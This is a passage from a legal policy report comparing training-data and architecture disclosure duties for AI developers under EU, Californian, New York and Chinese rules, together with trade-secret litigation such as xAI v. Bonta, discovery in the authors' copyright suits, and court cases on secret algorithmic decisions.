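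The model's training compute is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk and below California's threshold for a frontier model. The company must therefore give the AI Office extensive safety information as well as the ordinary documentation, but SB 53 does not require it to disclose anything to California. This is true whatever its revenue, which matters under SB 53 only if a company has a frontier model. Further reinforcement learning could bring the model under SB 53, because the law also counts later training, and another 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations would take the total to California's threshold.

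The company must start its EU work well before the release. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross 10²⁵ operations and, because it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. By 15 October it needs the documents in both annexes, a copyright policy and the public summary. Given the systemic risk, making the weights freely available would not exempt it from any of these requirements. For California, it must post its answers to the twelve topics by the same date. It can prepare both public documents from one internal record of its datasets, but it can't reuse the EU summary as its Californian disclosure, because AB 2013 also requires details that the summary doesn't, such as when the company first used each dataset.

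If the company fills in the Code's form, the AI Office can learn on request that the model has 400 billion parameters. A hospital software firm that builds on the model learns only that it has between 100 and 500 billion, and the public learns nothing about its size. The company must explain to the Office how it filtered its data, but the page it publishes under California's AB 2013 need only say that it filtered the data and for what purpose. If it trained on a licensed newspaper archive, AB 2013 requires it to disclose that it licensed some data, but not the terms of the contract.

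In December the AI Office asks for the technical documentation. The company may not refuse because the design is a trade secret, though it should mark which parts are confidential. If it ignores the request, it could be fined up to €60 million, which is 3 per cent of its turnover. If it had released the same model in May 2025, it would have until August 2027 to meet its EU duties under Article 53, but AB 2013 would have required its Californian disclosure page by 1 January 2026.

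| Duty | Who owes it | Data | Architecture | Who receives it | Trade secrets | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Annex XI | Providers of general-purpose models; some open-source models exempt | Provenance, selection, filtering, amount | Design, parameters, reasons for main choices | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Provider must supply them; Article 78 binds the recipients | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
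| EU, Annex XII | The same | Type, provenance, curation | Architecture and parameters; a size range under the Code | Companies that build on the model | Law reserves their protection but sets a minimum | The same |
| EU, public summary | All providers of general-purpose models | Kinds and main sources, processing | None, except the name of any earlier model modified | Everyone | Template limits the detail | The same |
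| EU, evaluation under Article 92 | Providers whose model the Commission decides to evaluate | Not named, but not excluded | Source code, weights and internal state | Commission and its appointed experts | Article 78 and checks on experts | The same |
| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI released since 2022; narrow exemptions | Twelve topics | None | Everyone | No exception | None in the law itself; probably $2,500 per violation under another statute |
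| California SB 53 | Mainly developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | None required | None required | Everyone; some reports go only to the state | Developer may redact, with reasons | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | None required | None required | Everyone; incident reports go to the state | Developer may redact | $1 million, then $3 million |
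| China, Interim Measures | Providers of generative AI to the public | Source, scale, type, labelling rules | Mechanisms of the algorithm | Regulators, on inspection | Officials must keep them confidential | Depends on the law broken; can include suspension of the service |

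## How far governments may force trade secrets into the open

California's AB 2013 makes no exception for trade secrets, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has asked the federal courts to stop the state from enforcing it. Two parts of the United States Constitution limit what a legislature can make a company publish. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, including the right to stay silent. As of late November 2026, no court had issued a final ruling on how either applies to AB 2013.

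### xAI v. Bonta

xAI sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It claimed that the law took its property, forced it to speak, and was too vague to follow. The next day it posted a short summary of its data that, it said, gave away no secrets. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law while the case continued.

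On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) goes through his order claim by claim. Bernal did reject California's argument that xAI had no standing to sue. He found that the company faced a credible risk of enforcement, because it clearly did not want to disclose any more and the state would not rule out acting against it. A developer can therefore challenge a disclosure law without waiting for a penalty.

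xAI argued that the law is vague because it does not define "dataset" or "data point" and its list of topics is open-ended. Bernal observed that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint with no apparent trouble, and that an open-ended list can still give fair warning. He left some questions for later, such as whether a developer must describe the data behind systems it licenses from others, because xAI had not said that it used such systems.

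California's AB2013 leaves open how much detail developers must disclose about their training data. Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that OpenAI and Anthropic have posted fairly general summaries. If the Attorney General accepts those, xAI will find it hard to argue that compliance would force it to reveal any trade secrets.

To get a preliminary injunction, xAI had to show that it would probably win the case, and Bernal decided only that it had not yet done so. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026) stresses that he did not hold that the law is constitutional. xAI can present better evidence and may still win at trial. Meanwhile, the duty to publish remains in force, and a developer that ignores it in the hope that xAI will win is taking a risk.

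xAI appealed, and Bernal paused the case in his own court. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, heard argument on 18 November. It had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The appeal concerns only the temporary relief, but a published ruling on which legal tests apply would bind the federal trial courts in all nine states.

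### When publication takes property

The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the Takings Clause protects trade secrets, even though a government that publishes one gains no property of its own. Monsanto had to submit research data to the Environmental Protection Agency to register its pesticides. The agency could use the data when considering rivals' applications and disclose some of it to the public.

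The result depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978, the statute guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies marked as trade secrets. Monsanto had relied on that guarantee, so breaking it was a taking. Monsanto lost on the data it had submitted before 1972, when there was no such guarantee, and after 1978, when the amended statute set out what the agency might do with the data.

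Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that courts assess a regulation in two stages. They first ask whether it eliminates "all economically beneficial use" of the property. If it does, the government must pay, whatever its reasons. This is the total-loss rule. If some value remains, courts weigh three factors from *Penn Central* (1978), a dispute over an office tower that New York would not allow above Grand Central Terminal:

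1. how much economic value the owner loses
2. whether the regulation upsets expectations on which the owner reasonably invested
3. the "character" of the government's action, meaning roughly how closely it resembles an ordinary seizure, such as taking land for a road

Musser describes the meaning of the third factor as often mysterious.

xAI wants to avoid this weighing altogether. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), its lawyers argue that a trade secret consists of the right to keep others out, so publication appropriates the whole of it. They rely on *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that California had taken property by making farms admit union organisers. The logic is neat, but it would require a state to pay for every trade secret it made public, however minor the secret and however great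 the danger.

One appeals judge has accepted similar reasoning. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand to the state, which could publish them. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit struck down the law by two votes to one, but the two judges in the majority disagreed about why. Judge Selya applied the total-loss rule, because publication would destroy the secret. Judge Torruella would have limited that rule to land, and found that the law failed under the *Penn Central* factors. Lawyers can cite the result, but later courts have no majority reasoning to follow. Musser knows of no other case in which a court has struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets.

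The Ninth Circuit has been less sympathetic to companies. In 2025, in *PhRMA v. Stolfi*, it upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report on their prices and revenue. Oregon can publish trade secrets from these reports only if it finds that doing so serves the public interest, according to PYMNTS. xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which supports the drug companies' request for Supreme Court review, says the court refused to apply an automatic rule to intangible property and held that companies in a "highly regulated" industry had no reasonable expectation that their secrets would stay secret.

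xAI objects that pesticides and tobacco were highly regulated too, yet Monsanto and Philip Morris won. This is a fair criticism of the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, but it does not give xAI what Monsanto had, which was an explicit promise. xAI points instead to the general laws that protect trade secrets. In *Monsanto* the Supreme Court did not treat the general federal statute against leaks by officials as a guarantee of confidentiality.

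California faces a difficulty too, because generative AI was hardly a highly regulated industry when xAI began work in 2023. The state argued that xAI should have expected more scrutiny even though the technology was new. Any company in a promising new industry could expect more scrutiny, so if the argument succeeds, the second factor will protect very few such companies.

The Supreme Court may decide how far governments can force companies to disclose trade secrets. SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026), which tracks the Oregon case under its new name, lists two questions, one about compelled speech and one about whether companies in highly regulated industries can ever reasonably expect to keep their trade secrets. On 22 June 2026 the Court asked the federal government whether to hear the case (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). Morgan (2026), of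 the Washington Legal Foundation, says the Court makes such requests in only about a dozen cases a term. A ruling for the drug companies would weaken two of California's defences of AB 2013.

### A data summary and an architecture specification

Bernal rejected xAI's property claim at an early step, because xAI had not identified a secret that the law would make it publish. Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, quote his criticism of its "generalized, abstract pleading". He accepted that datasets, and details about them, could in theory be trade secrets. But xAI had mostly described the industry and had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. It could still allege this without publishing anything, because a court can let a company file such details under seal.

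Even if xAI did identify a secret, such as a new rule for choosing web pages that improves a model's mathematics, the economic loss from disclosure would be small, because a developer can say that it filters its data without revealing how. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) makes this argument with a similar example. The names of sources are more sensitive. xAI says that rivals would immediately try to acquire any source they lacked, which is plausible for an obscure archive that only xAI has licensed, but not for "public web pages".

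xAI's expectations depend on the model. It released Grok-1 in November 2023, two months before a legislator introduced AB 2013, so it has a reasonable complaint that the law reaches back to cover it. It released Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025, after the governor had signed the law, and could not reasonably have expected to say nothing about their data. Any dataset that it collected earlier and used again falls somewhere between the two.

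On the character of the law, Hattingh notes that a data summary can help people judge a model's limitations, the risk that someone has poisoned its data, and the reliability of its test scores. He concedes that the public's interest is less obvious than it is for food ingredients, and that disclosure to a regulator might satisfy part of it. Even so, the loss is small and the purpose legitimate, so a requirement to publish a summary as general as OpenAI's would probably survive a legal challenge.

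Suppose a state required every developer of a closed model to publish its full architecture in enough detail for an engineer to rebuild the network. The developer could easily identify the secret, but how much it lost would depend on what the court counted as the property. If the design is worth $200 million as a secret and the company is worth $10 billion, publication destroys the secret's entire value, which is 2 per cent of the company's value. Courts usually consider the whole parcel in disputes over land, but in *Monsanto* the Supreme Court considered the secret data themselves, which favours the developer. The state could reply that the developer may still use its design and that its weights remain secret.

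A developer that designed its model before the law existed would also have a strong claim that it expected to keep the design secret. The character of the law would not help the state much either, because publication would give the design to competitors, while the novelist and the safety assessor do not need it published. Such a law would probably fail if it covered existing models without compensation. It would have a better chance if it covered only future models, or if the state had evidence that a particular design was dangerous. Musser notes that states have traditionally had more freedom to regulate property when protecting public health. A developer that has already released its weights would have no secret to protect.

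### Compelled speech

The First Amendment claim depends mostly on which of three tests the court applies, not on whether the information is a trade secret.

| Test | What the government must show | Who wants it for AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it | xAI |
| *Central Hudson* (1980), or intermediate scrutiny | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | California, in the trial court; Judge Bernal applied it |
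| *Zauderer* (1985) | The required statement is factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest, and not unduly burdensome | Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit organisation supporting California |

The second and third tests apply to commercial speech, which has less protection than political speech. *Central Hudson* was about a ban on advertising by electricity companies. In *Zauderer*, a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to mention that they might still owe court costs.

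xAI argues that commercial speech means speech that proposes a sale, and that AB 2013 makes it speak when it is not advertising anything. On its reading, *Zauderer* covers only the correction of misleading advertisements and *Central Hudson* only restrictions on speech, which leaves strict scrutiny. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) reply that the Supreme Court said only that commercial speech is "usually" defined this way, and that xAI left out that word when it quoted the passage to the Ninth Circuit. They add that the Ninth Circuit has already applied *Zauderer* to disclosures that do not correct a deception. Nor can a company's wish to stay silent decide the matter, since a drug manufacturer gains nothing by listing side effects. Within the Ninth Circuit this reply is convincing, but the Supreme Court could still adopt xAI's narrower reading.

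xAI also relies on *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). In that case the Ninth Circuit ruled against a California law that made social media companies report how they treated certain controversial kinds of content, because the answers would reveal their opinions on disputed political questions. Most of AB 2013's topics ask only for facts, such as when the developer collected its data. But a developer must also explain why it cleaned the data. If it had removed articles because it thought them politically biased, an honest explanation could come close to an opinion. That would be a good reason to challenge one topic, but a poor one to strike down the rest.

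Bernal held that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because it gives people information for choosing between products. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could use that information. But he had too little evidence to decide whether the law required more than necessary, and he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this claim, which he did not say of its other two.

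In May, xAI told the Ninth Circuit that the ruling was "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). California answered in July that the law advanced "an important governmental interest" in transparency (Weld, *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, 2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute, which normally defends free speech against the government, supported California. It argues that courts should be more lenient towards laws that bring out accurate information about commercial products (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

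*9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed doubtful about xAI's case at the argument on 18 November and cited recent rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. But Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

xAI had pressed the same question in its Supreme Court brief. Shoppers would love to know how Rolex chooses who may buy its most coveted watches. If a state may demand anything that could influence a purchase, and its only aim is to inform purchasers, then every disclosure law achieves its aim by definition and the test excludes nothing.

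A court could allow California to compel disclosure only if the information describes the product itself, buyers or their advisers have a realistic use for it, and the state asks for no more detail than that use requires. A data summary would probably meet these conditions, but a full architecture specification probably would not, because hardly any customer could use details such as the width of a layer. A victory for xAI's theory would affect much more than AB 2013. Sokhansanj warns that it would call into question SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and many ordinary disclosure rules in finance, health and environmental protection.

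### Europe and the trade agreements

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 protects companies against people who obtain or reveal their secrets unlawfully. Article 1 leaves in place any EU or national rule that requires companies to disclose information, including trade secrets, to the public or to the authorities for reasons of public interest. Article 5 also protects people who reveal a secret to expose wrongdoing, as long as they act to protect the general public interest. This helps an employee who reports that a developer trained on pirated books, but it does not give a novelist the right to demand a list of the books used.

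A developer therefore could not use the directive to resist the AI Act's documentation duties. It would have to rely on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects property and the freedom to conduct a business and allows only proportionate limits on these rights. The AI Act should be easier to defend against such a challenge because it requires a general summary to be public but keeps the detailed documents confidential.

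Some trade agreements limit when governments can demand source code. Under Article 19.16 of the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, a government may not make a company from another member country hand over its source code, or an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of selling its software. However, a regulator or court may require the code for a specific investigation, inspection, enforcement action or similar proceeding, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. The 2020 trade agreement between the EU and the United Kingdom contains a similar ban, with exceptions for courts, competition authorities and online safety regulators.

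These clauses do not mention training data, so governments can require a summary of it without breaching them. A brief description of an architecture, such as "a transformer with 96 layers", is not source code. A full specification comes closer to an algorithm expressed in code. If a US state required a Canadian developer to publish one before selling its model, Canada would have grounds to complain, though the developer would normally have to persuade the Canadian government to bring the dispute. A confidential inspection of one model fits the exceptions much better than a rule requiring every company to publish its design.

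### Drafting a law that survives

A legislature that wants more detail than AB 2013 requires can reduce the risk of losing in court. Musser's first drafting suggestion, which follows from *Monsanto*, is that a law requiring companies to submit information for a licence or other benefit should not promise to keep that information secret. Companies that submit it then have less reason to expect secrecy. Critics reply that the state may not make a company give up a constitutional right in exchange for permission to do business. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) supports them, because the Supreme Court refused to treat a farmer's ordinary sale of raisins as a special benefit for which the government could demand property in return. A developer would argue that selling a chatbot is not a special benefit either. Musser's suggestion also does little for models that developers built before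 the law existed.

A second precaution is to give companies a way to claim compensation. The Massachusetts tobacco law had no such procedure, and the First Circuit struck it down. The pesticide law sent disputes over payment to arbitration, and the Supreme Court accepted that companies had to go through arbitration first. A court is less likely to block a whole statute for taking a few secrets if companies can claim compensation. But compensation could be expensive. There is no agreed method of valuing a training recipe, every developer would have an incentive to exaggerate, and a state might quietly stop enforcing a law that produced large bills. Compensation also does not answer a claim of compelled speech.

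The legislature can also ask for less detail, such as a range instead of an exact number of tokens. This greatly helps the state defend against a property claim, because a vague enough statement reveals no secret. But it can weaken the state's defence against a speech claim. Under *Central Hudson*, the state must show that the disclosure directly advances its purpose, and a summary with almost no useful information does little to advance it. The state should therefore be able to say who will use each item and for what.

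Finally, developers can file the sensitive details confidentially with a regulator. The secret then keeps its value, so there is much less loss to compensate. But the public learns nothing, and novelists and other copyright holders cannot use the filings to bring lawsuits. Confidential filing also conflicts with Musser's advice not to promise secrecy, because developers will want that promise. A legislature that expects to publish some of the material later, such as after a serious accident, should write that exception into the law before the first company files. If it promises complete secrecy and then changes its mind, it will be in the same position as the Environmental Protection Agency in *Monsanto* and will probably have to pay compensation.

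## Disclosure ordered by courts or owed to affected people

A confidential filing with a regulator protects a developer's secrets, but it doesn't give a novelist evidence that the developer copied her book. If she sues, she can ask a court to order the developer to hand over such evidence. Someone who loses a phone contract or goes to prison partly because of a secret program may also have a right to an explanation. Courts and regulators decide these disputes one at a time, and they usually look for a way to show the secret to a few people without publishing it.

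### How a court weighs a secret against a need

In an American civil case, each side can demand documents and data from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Under the federal rules, the material must be relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to what is at stake. Trade secrets are not automatically exempt. A developer that objects normally has to show that the material is secret and that disclosing it would cause harm. The other side must then show that the material is relevant and necessary to argue its case. If both sides succeed, the judge weighs the need against the harm.

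A claim of secrecy rarely prevents disclosure at this last step, because the judge can issue a protective order limiting who may see the evidence and what they may do with it. If only the novelist's lawyers and an outside expert can search the files, rivals learn nothing unless the files leak. The secret also keeps its value, so the constitutional objections to forced publication largely don't apply.

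Developers can resist disclosure better by arguing that the information is irrelevant than by arguing that it is secret. The novelist's claim depends largely on whether the training data contains her book, while the number of layers in the network is almost irrelevant to it. Even a relevant request can fail if the developer has already produced enough, as the US District Court for the Northern District of California found in its *Order on Discovery Motions* (2025) in a group of authors' case against OpenAI.

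Several groups of authors are also suing OpenAI in New York. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025), which the two sides drafted together, has three levels of confidentiality: "confidential", "attorneys' eyes only" and "source code". The source-code level also covers engineering specifications that describe the structure of software in detail, so it would probably cover a full account of a model's architecture. Only outside lawyers and up to three approved outside experts may see this material, so the authors who are suing may not. No more than 50 consecutive pages of code may be printed.

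The developer chooses the label for each document, and choosing a restrictive one has few drawbacks for it. By July 2025 the parties were disputing how often OpenAI had used the attorneys'-eyes-only label, and Wang (2025), in *Authors Guild v. OpenAI Inc*, was addressing a review of up to 667,000 documents. A lawyer who cannot show a document to her client cannot ask the client what it means, so excessive labelling can weaken a case even when the lawyer has all the evidence.

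Discovery can also cover a developer's agreements with other companies. In the California case, Microsoft agreed to produce its agreements with OpenAI and any agreement since January 2019 that gave either company the right to use text for training language models, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025). AB 2013 requires a developer to summarise the sources or owners of its datasets and say whether it bought or licensed any of them, but these agreements would also show the terms of those deals.

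### Inside the inspection room

In 2024, authors suing OpenAI in California obtained what Futurism describes as the first access the company had given any outsider to its training data. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that a magistrate judge adopted the procedure the two sides had agreed on. Reviewers would work in a secure room, on a computer cut off from the internet and other networks. According to TechStory, they had to sign non-disclosure agreements and leave their phones and cameras outside.

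Anthropic agreed a very similar procedure with the authors who sued it in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. The two sides set out each step in a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code Inspection* (2025):

1. The authors' side names everyone who will enter the room at least three days before that person's first visit. Each reviewer signs a non-disclosure agreement, shows government photo identification and signs a log on arrival and departure.
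2. Anthropic supplies the room, at its San Francisco offices or another secure place of its choice, and an offline computer. The computer holds a directory of the training data and a brief description of how Anthropic has arranged the files.
3. The reviewers search the files with Python, a programming language, and standard packages for analysing data and text. They can ask for other software if they supply it five days ahead.
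4. They take notes by hand or on a computer that Anthropic provides. They may record which files they found but may not copy any of the data into their notes. Anthropic may watch from outside the room, and only to prevent copying.
5. To take evidence away, they save excerpts in a folder named "Print Request", with the file name and location of each. Anthropic has five business days to produce copies or object. If the two sides cannot settle an objection, the judge decides.

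On the disclosure scale set out earlier, the reviewers have close to full access, which lets them run a membership check. An expert with a list of the authors' titles can search for distinctive sentences from each book and record every file that contains them. But the lawyers must still negotiate which data Anthropic will put on the computer, and a search of those files cannot reveal a dataset that the company left out.

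Litigants have therefore argued as much over what the developer must produce as over the rules for inspecting it. OpenAI had given the California authors two datasets taken from LibGen, an online library of pirated books. They also wanted all of "English Colang", another dataset used to train GPT-4. OpenAI offered only documents of 20,000 words or more, arguing that producing everything would be burdensome and less secure. On 27 January 2025 the court ordered it to produce the whole dataset, as Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) recounts. OpenAI's cut-off would have excluded short stories and novels stored as separate chapters.

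The court did accept OpenAI's concern about security. Although the authors' lawyers could see everything, the court sealed the dataset's size and technical specifications from the public. It also told the parties to file a new security plan under seal.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a similar case over the Llama models, the court let authors find out whether parts of their books were in datasets used for fine-tuning. But it refused to make Meta produce the original data, because the volume of data would have made this too burdensome.

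Inspection cannot recover data that a developer has deleted. The authors suing OpenAI in New York wanted it to explain why it had deleted datasets of pirated books, and OpenAI resisted, according to *OpenAI desperate to avoid explaining why it deleted pirated book datasets*. Once a lawsuit begins, a court can order a company to stop deleting evidence. In May 2025 the New York court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversation logs that it would otherwise have erased. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) explains that this general duty ended on 26 September, although OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside.

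In *Daily News LP v. Microsoft*, the court ordered OpenAI to draw random samples from a month of American users' conversations. The news publishers had good reason to want evidence of how often ChatGPT repeated their articles, but the users had no part in the dispute and had expected nobody to read their conversations. Privacy is a stronger objection here than trade secrecy. Sampling limits the intrusion but does not remove it.

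### What the books cases revealed

Discovery revealed details that Anthropic had not published about how it obtained books. Judge William Alsup wrote in his June 2025 ruling in *Bartz* that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, mostly from LibGen and a similar site, PiLiMi. The company later bought print books in bulk, cut off their bindings and scanned them.

The legal result depended on this difference. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) reports Alsup's position that a company may train on books it bought legally, but not on illegal copies. An author could not have learned from a membership check alone which kind of copy Anthropic had.

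Anthropic agreed to settle in August 2025, after Alsup had allowed the authors to sue on behalf of a large class of copyright owners. On 20 July 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved a fund of $1.5 billion for 482,460 works (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). This is about $3,000 a work before costs and fees, four times the usual statutory minimum of $750. The maximum for deliberate infringement is $150,000 a work, or more than $72 billion for the whole list, so Anthropic had a strong reason to avoid a trial. By April 2026, copyright owners had claimed payment for 91.3 per cent of the works.

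There are far fewer works than files, partly because the seven million files included duplicates. A book also qualified only if it had a standard identifying number and its owner had registered the copyright in the United States within certain time limits. The court overruled objections from authors who had not registered in time, but they keep whatever claims they have because the settlement covers only the works on the list. Authors with works on the list gave up claims over Anthropic's past copying, but not over its models' output or its conduct after 25 August 2025.

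The settlement sets no precedent for other developers, as The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* notes. Several people have appealed against its approval, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), and the last $450 million instalment is not due until September 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026*.

Discovery in *Kadrey v. Meta* produced similar evidence but a different result. In internal messages, Meta staff discussed the value of books and the urgency of getting more. The Authors Guild, a writers' organisation that supports such lawsuits, quotes one employee as saying that the "best resources we can think of are definitely books". Meta had downloaded pirated book collections by torrenting, a file-sharing method in which a computer usually uploads pieces of a file to others while downloading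 the rest.

On 25 June 2025, two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided that Meta's training on the authors' books was fair use. According to Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case*, he stressed that the authors had presented too little evidence of harm to the market for their work, and that he was not declaring such training lawful in general. The authors had proved where the books came from, but they lost on market harm, which inspecting the training data could not have shown.

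The case continued because of the evidence about torrenting. The authors claim that Meta distributed their books by uploading pieces of them. In March 2026 Chhabria let them add a claim that Meta contributed to other people's infringement (Daily Journal's *Judge allows Meta to amend copyright claim*). On the same day, the Supreme Court made claims of this kind harder to win, according to MLex. In July Chhabria told the authors that they must wait to appeal against his fair-use decision (Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc*). Under the timetable he set in March, the authors' next main brief is due on 11 December 2026 and the hearing is on 25 February 2027 (ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey v. Meta gets scheduling order*, 2026).

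### People judged by an algorithm

The novelist wants to know what went into a program, while a defendant, employee or borrower may need to know why a program produced a particular result about them. American courts have dealt with the secrecy of such programs in several ways.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a judge consider a risk score at sentencing even though the company that made the software would not tell anyone in the case how it weighted its factors. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The software, COMPAS, rated him a high risk for further offences, and the judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. The Supreme Court reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and public records used to calculate the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the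 sentence. It required future COMPAS reports to warn judges about the program's secrecy and other limitations, and it barred judges from letting the score determine a sentence.

Checking the inputs is useful but not enough. Loomis could have corrected a wrong date of birth, but he could not have found out whether the program gave too much weight to youth. A warning about this does not help a judge decide how much to discount the score.

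In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers challenged the district's use of secret software to estimate how much each of them had improved pupils' test results. The district could dismiss teachers with low scores. A federal judge found that the teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores and let their claim of unfair procedure go to trial. He did not order the software company to publish its method. He suggested that if secrecy made a fair procedure impossible, the district should stop using the scores for such decisions and the company could keep its secret. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

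This solution is attractive when a public body can choose another method, because nobody loses a trade secret and companies that want government customers have an incentive to make their products easier to check. It works less well when the secret evidence might show that someone is innocent, or when an author claims their work has already been copied.

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered disclosure of the source code for TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely it is that a mixed DNA sample includes a particular person's DNA. Prosecutors in a murder case had relied on the program, and Corey Pickett's lawyers wanted an expert to read the code before the trial court decided whether the evidence was reliable enough to use. The company offered an inspection with handwritten notes only and a million-dollar penalty for a leak, but the appeals court required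 access under a protective order instead. The court noted that reviewers of two comparable programs had found faults in the code.

In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argues that companies should have no special privilege to withhold trade secrets in criminal cases. Judges can already reject irrelevant or oppressive requests under ordinary rules, and protective orders can prevent leaks. The defendant is also unlikely to be one of the company's competitors. A privilege requires defendants to prove they need the information before they see it, even though they may be unable to show why it matters without seeing it.

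Companies reply that a leak could destroy a small firm with only one product, and that this risk may deter firms from developing useful forensic tools. They also argue that testing a program on samples with known answers is a better check than reading its code. A California appeals court accepted much of this in 2015, when it refused another murder defendant access to TrueAllele's code because he had not shown a particular need for it.

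The point about testing has some merit, but tests cover only the situations testers thought to try, and a defendant's DNA sample may be unusual. The risk of leaks justifies strict conditions on access, such as those in the Anthropic inspection, but not refusing access altogether. Wexler's argument is therefore the stronger one when the prosecution relies on the program to prove guilt. The defendant has much less need for access if investigators used the program only to find a lead and the case was then proved with other evidence.

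These precedents fit large language models imperfectly. An expert can read the source code of a DNA analysis program and follow each step from the sample to the result. The code of a language model mostly describes how to multiply billions of weights, and reading it would not explain why the model rated one job applicant below another. If a court had to examine such a rating, the applicant's expert would need to run the same version of the model with the same instructions and see how changing one fact about the applicant affected the result. The expert would need to be able to run the model, but would seldom need its training data or full architecture.

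### The European answer: show the secret to the judge

In Europe, the GDPR gives individuals a right to an explanation, entitling them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2025, a phone company had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her too risky. Austria's data protection authority ordered the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the rating, but the agency invoked trade secrecy.

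An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency had not explained the score properly, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the decision. CK went to a second court, whose expert wanted her to receive the mathematical formula, the value it assigned to each fact about her, and a list of other people's scores for comparison. The second court asked the EU court what the law required.

The EU court held that the agency had to explain in understandable terms how it had used CK's data. A good explanation might tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result. The formula alone would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. This requirement makes many disputes about secrecy easier to resolve, because an agency could explain a result without giving competitors the whole formula. For example, it could tell CK that she would have passed if she had lived at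 her address for two more years.

If a company believes that even the required information contains a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see, as the Court of Justice of the European Union explains in its summary. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, but the Court of Justice ruled that a country may not apply such a blanket exclusion.

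The company can therefore no longer judge its own secrecy claim. This improves on *Loomis*, where neither the defendant nor the court saw how the program weighted its factors. However, CK has to trust an official who may lack the expertise to find a fault in the formula, and she might not see enough to point one out herself. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* expects further questions about when and how companies should consult the authorities, which will also have more work to do.

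The EU's Trade Secrets Directive offers a partial remedy in lawsuits over the misuse of trade secrets. When a court restricts access to documents in such a lawsuit, it must let at least one person from each side see them, as well as the lawyers. The "attorneys' eyes only" level in the New York cases does not guarantee this. The rule did not apply directly to CK's case, which was not a trade secrets lawsuit, but a judge could use the same method.

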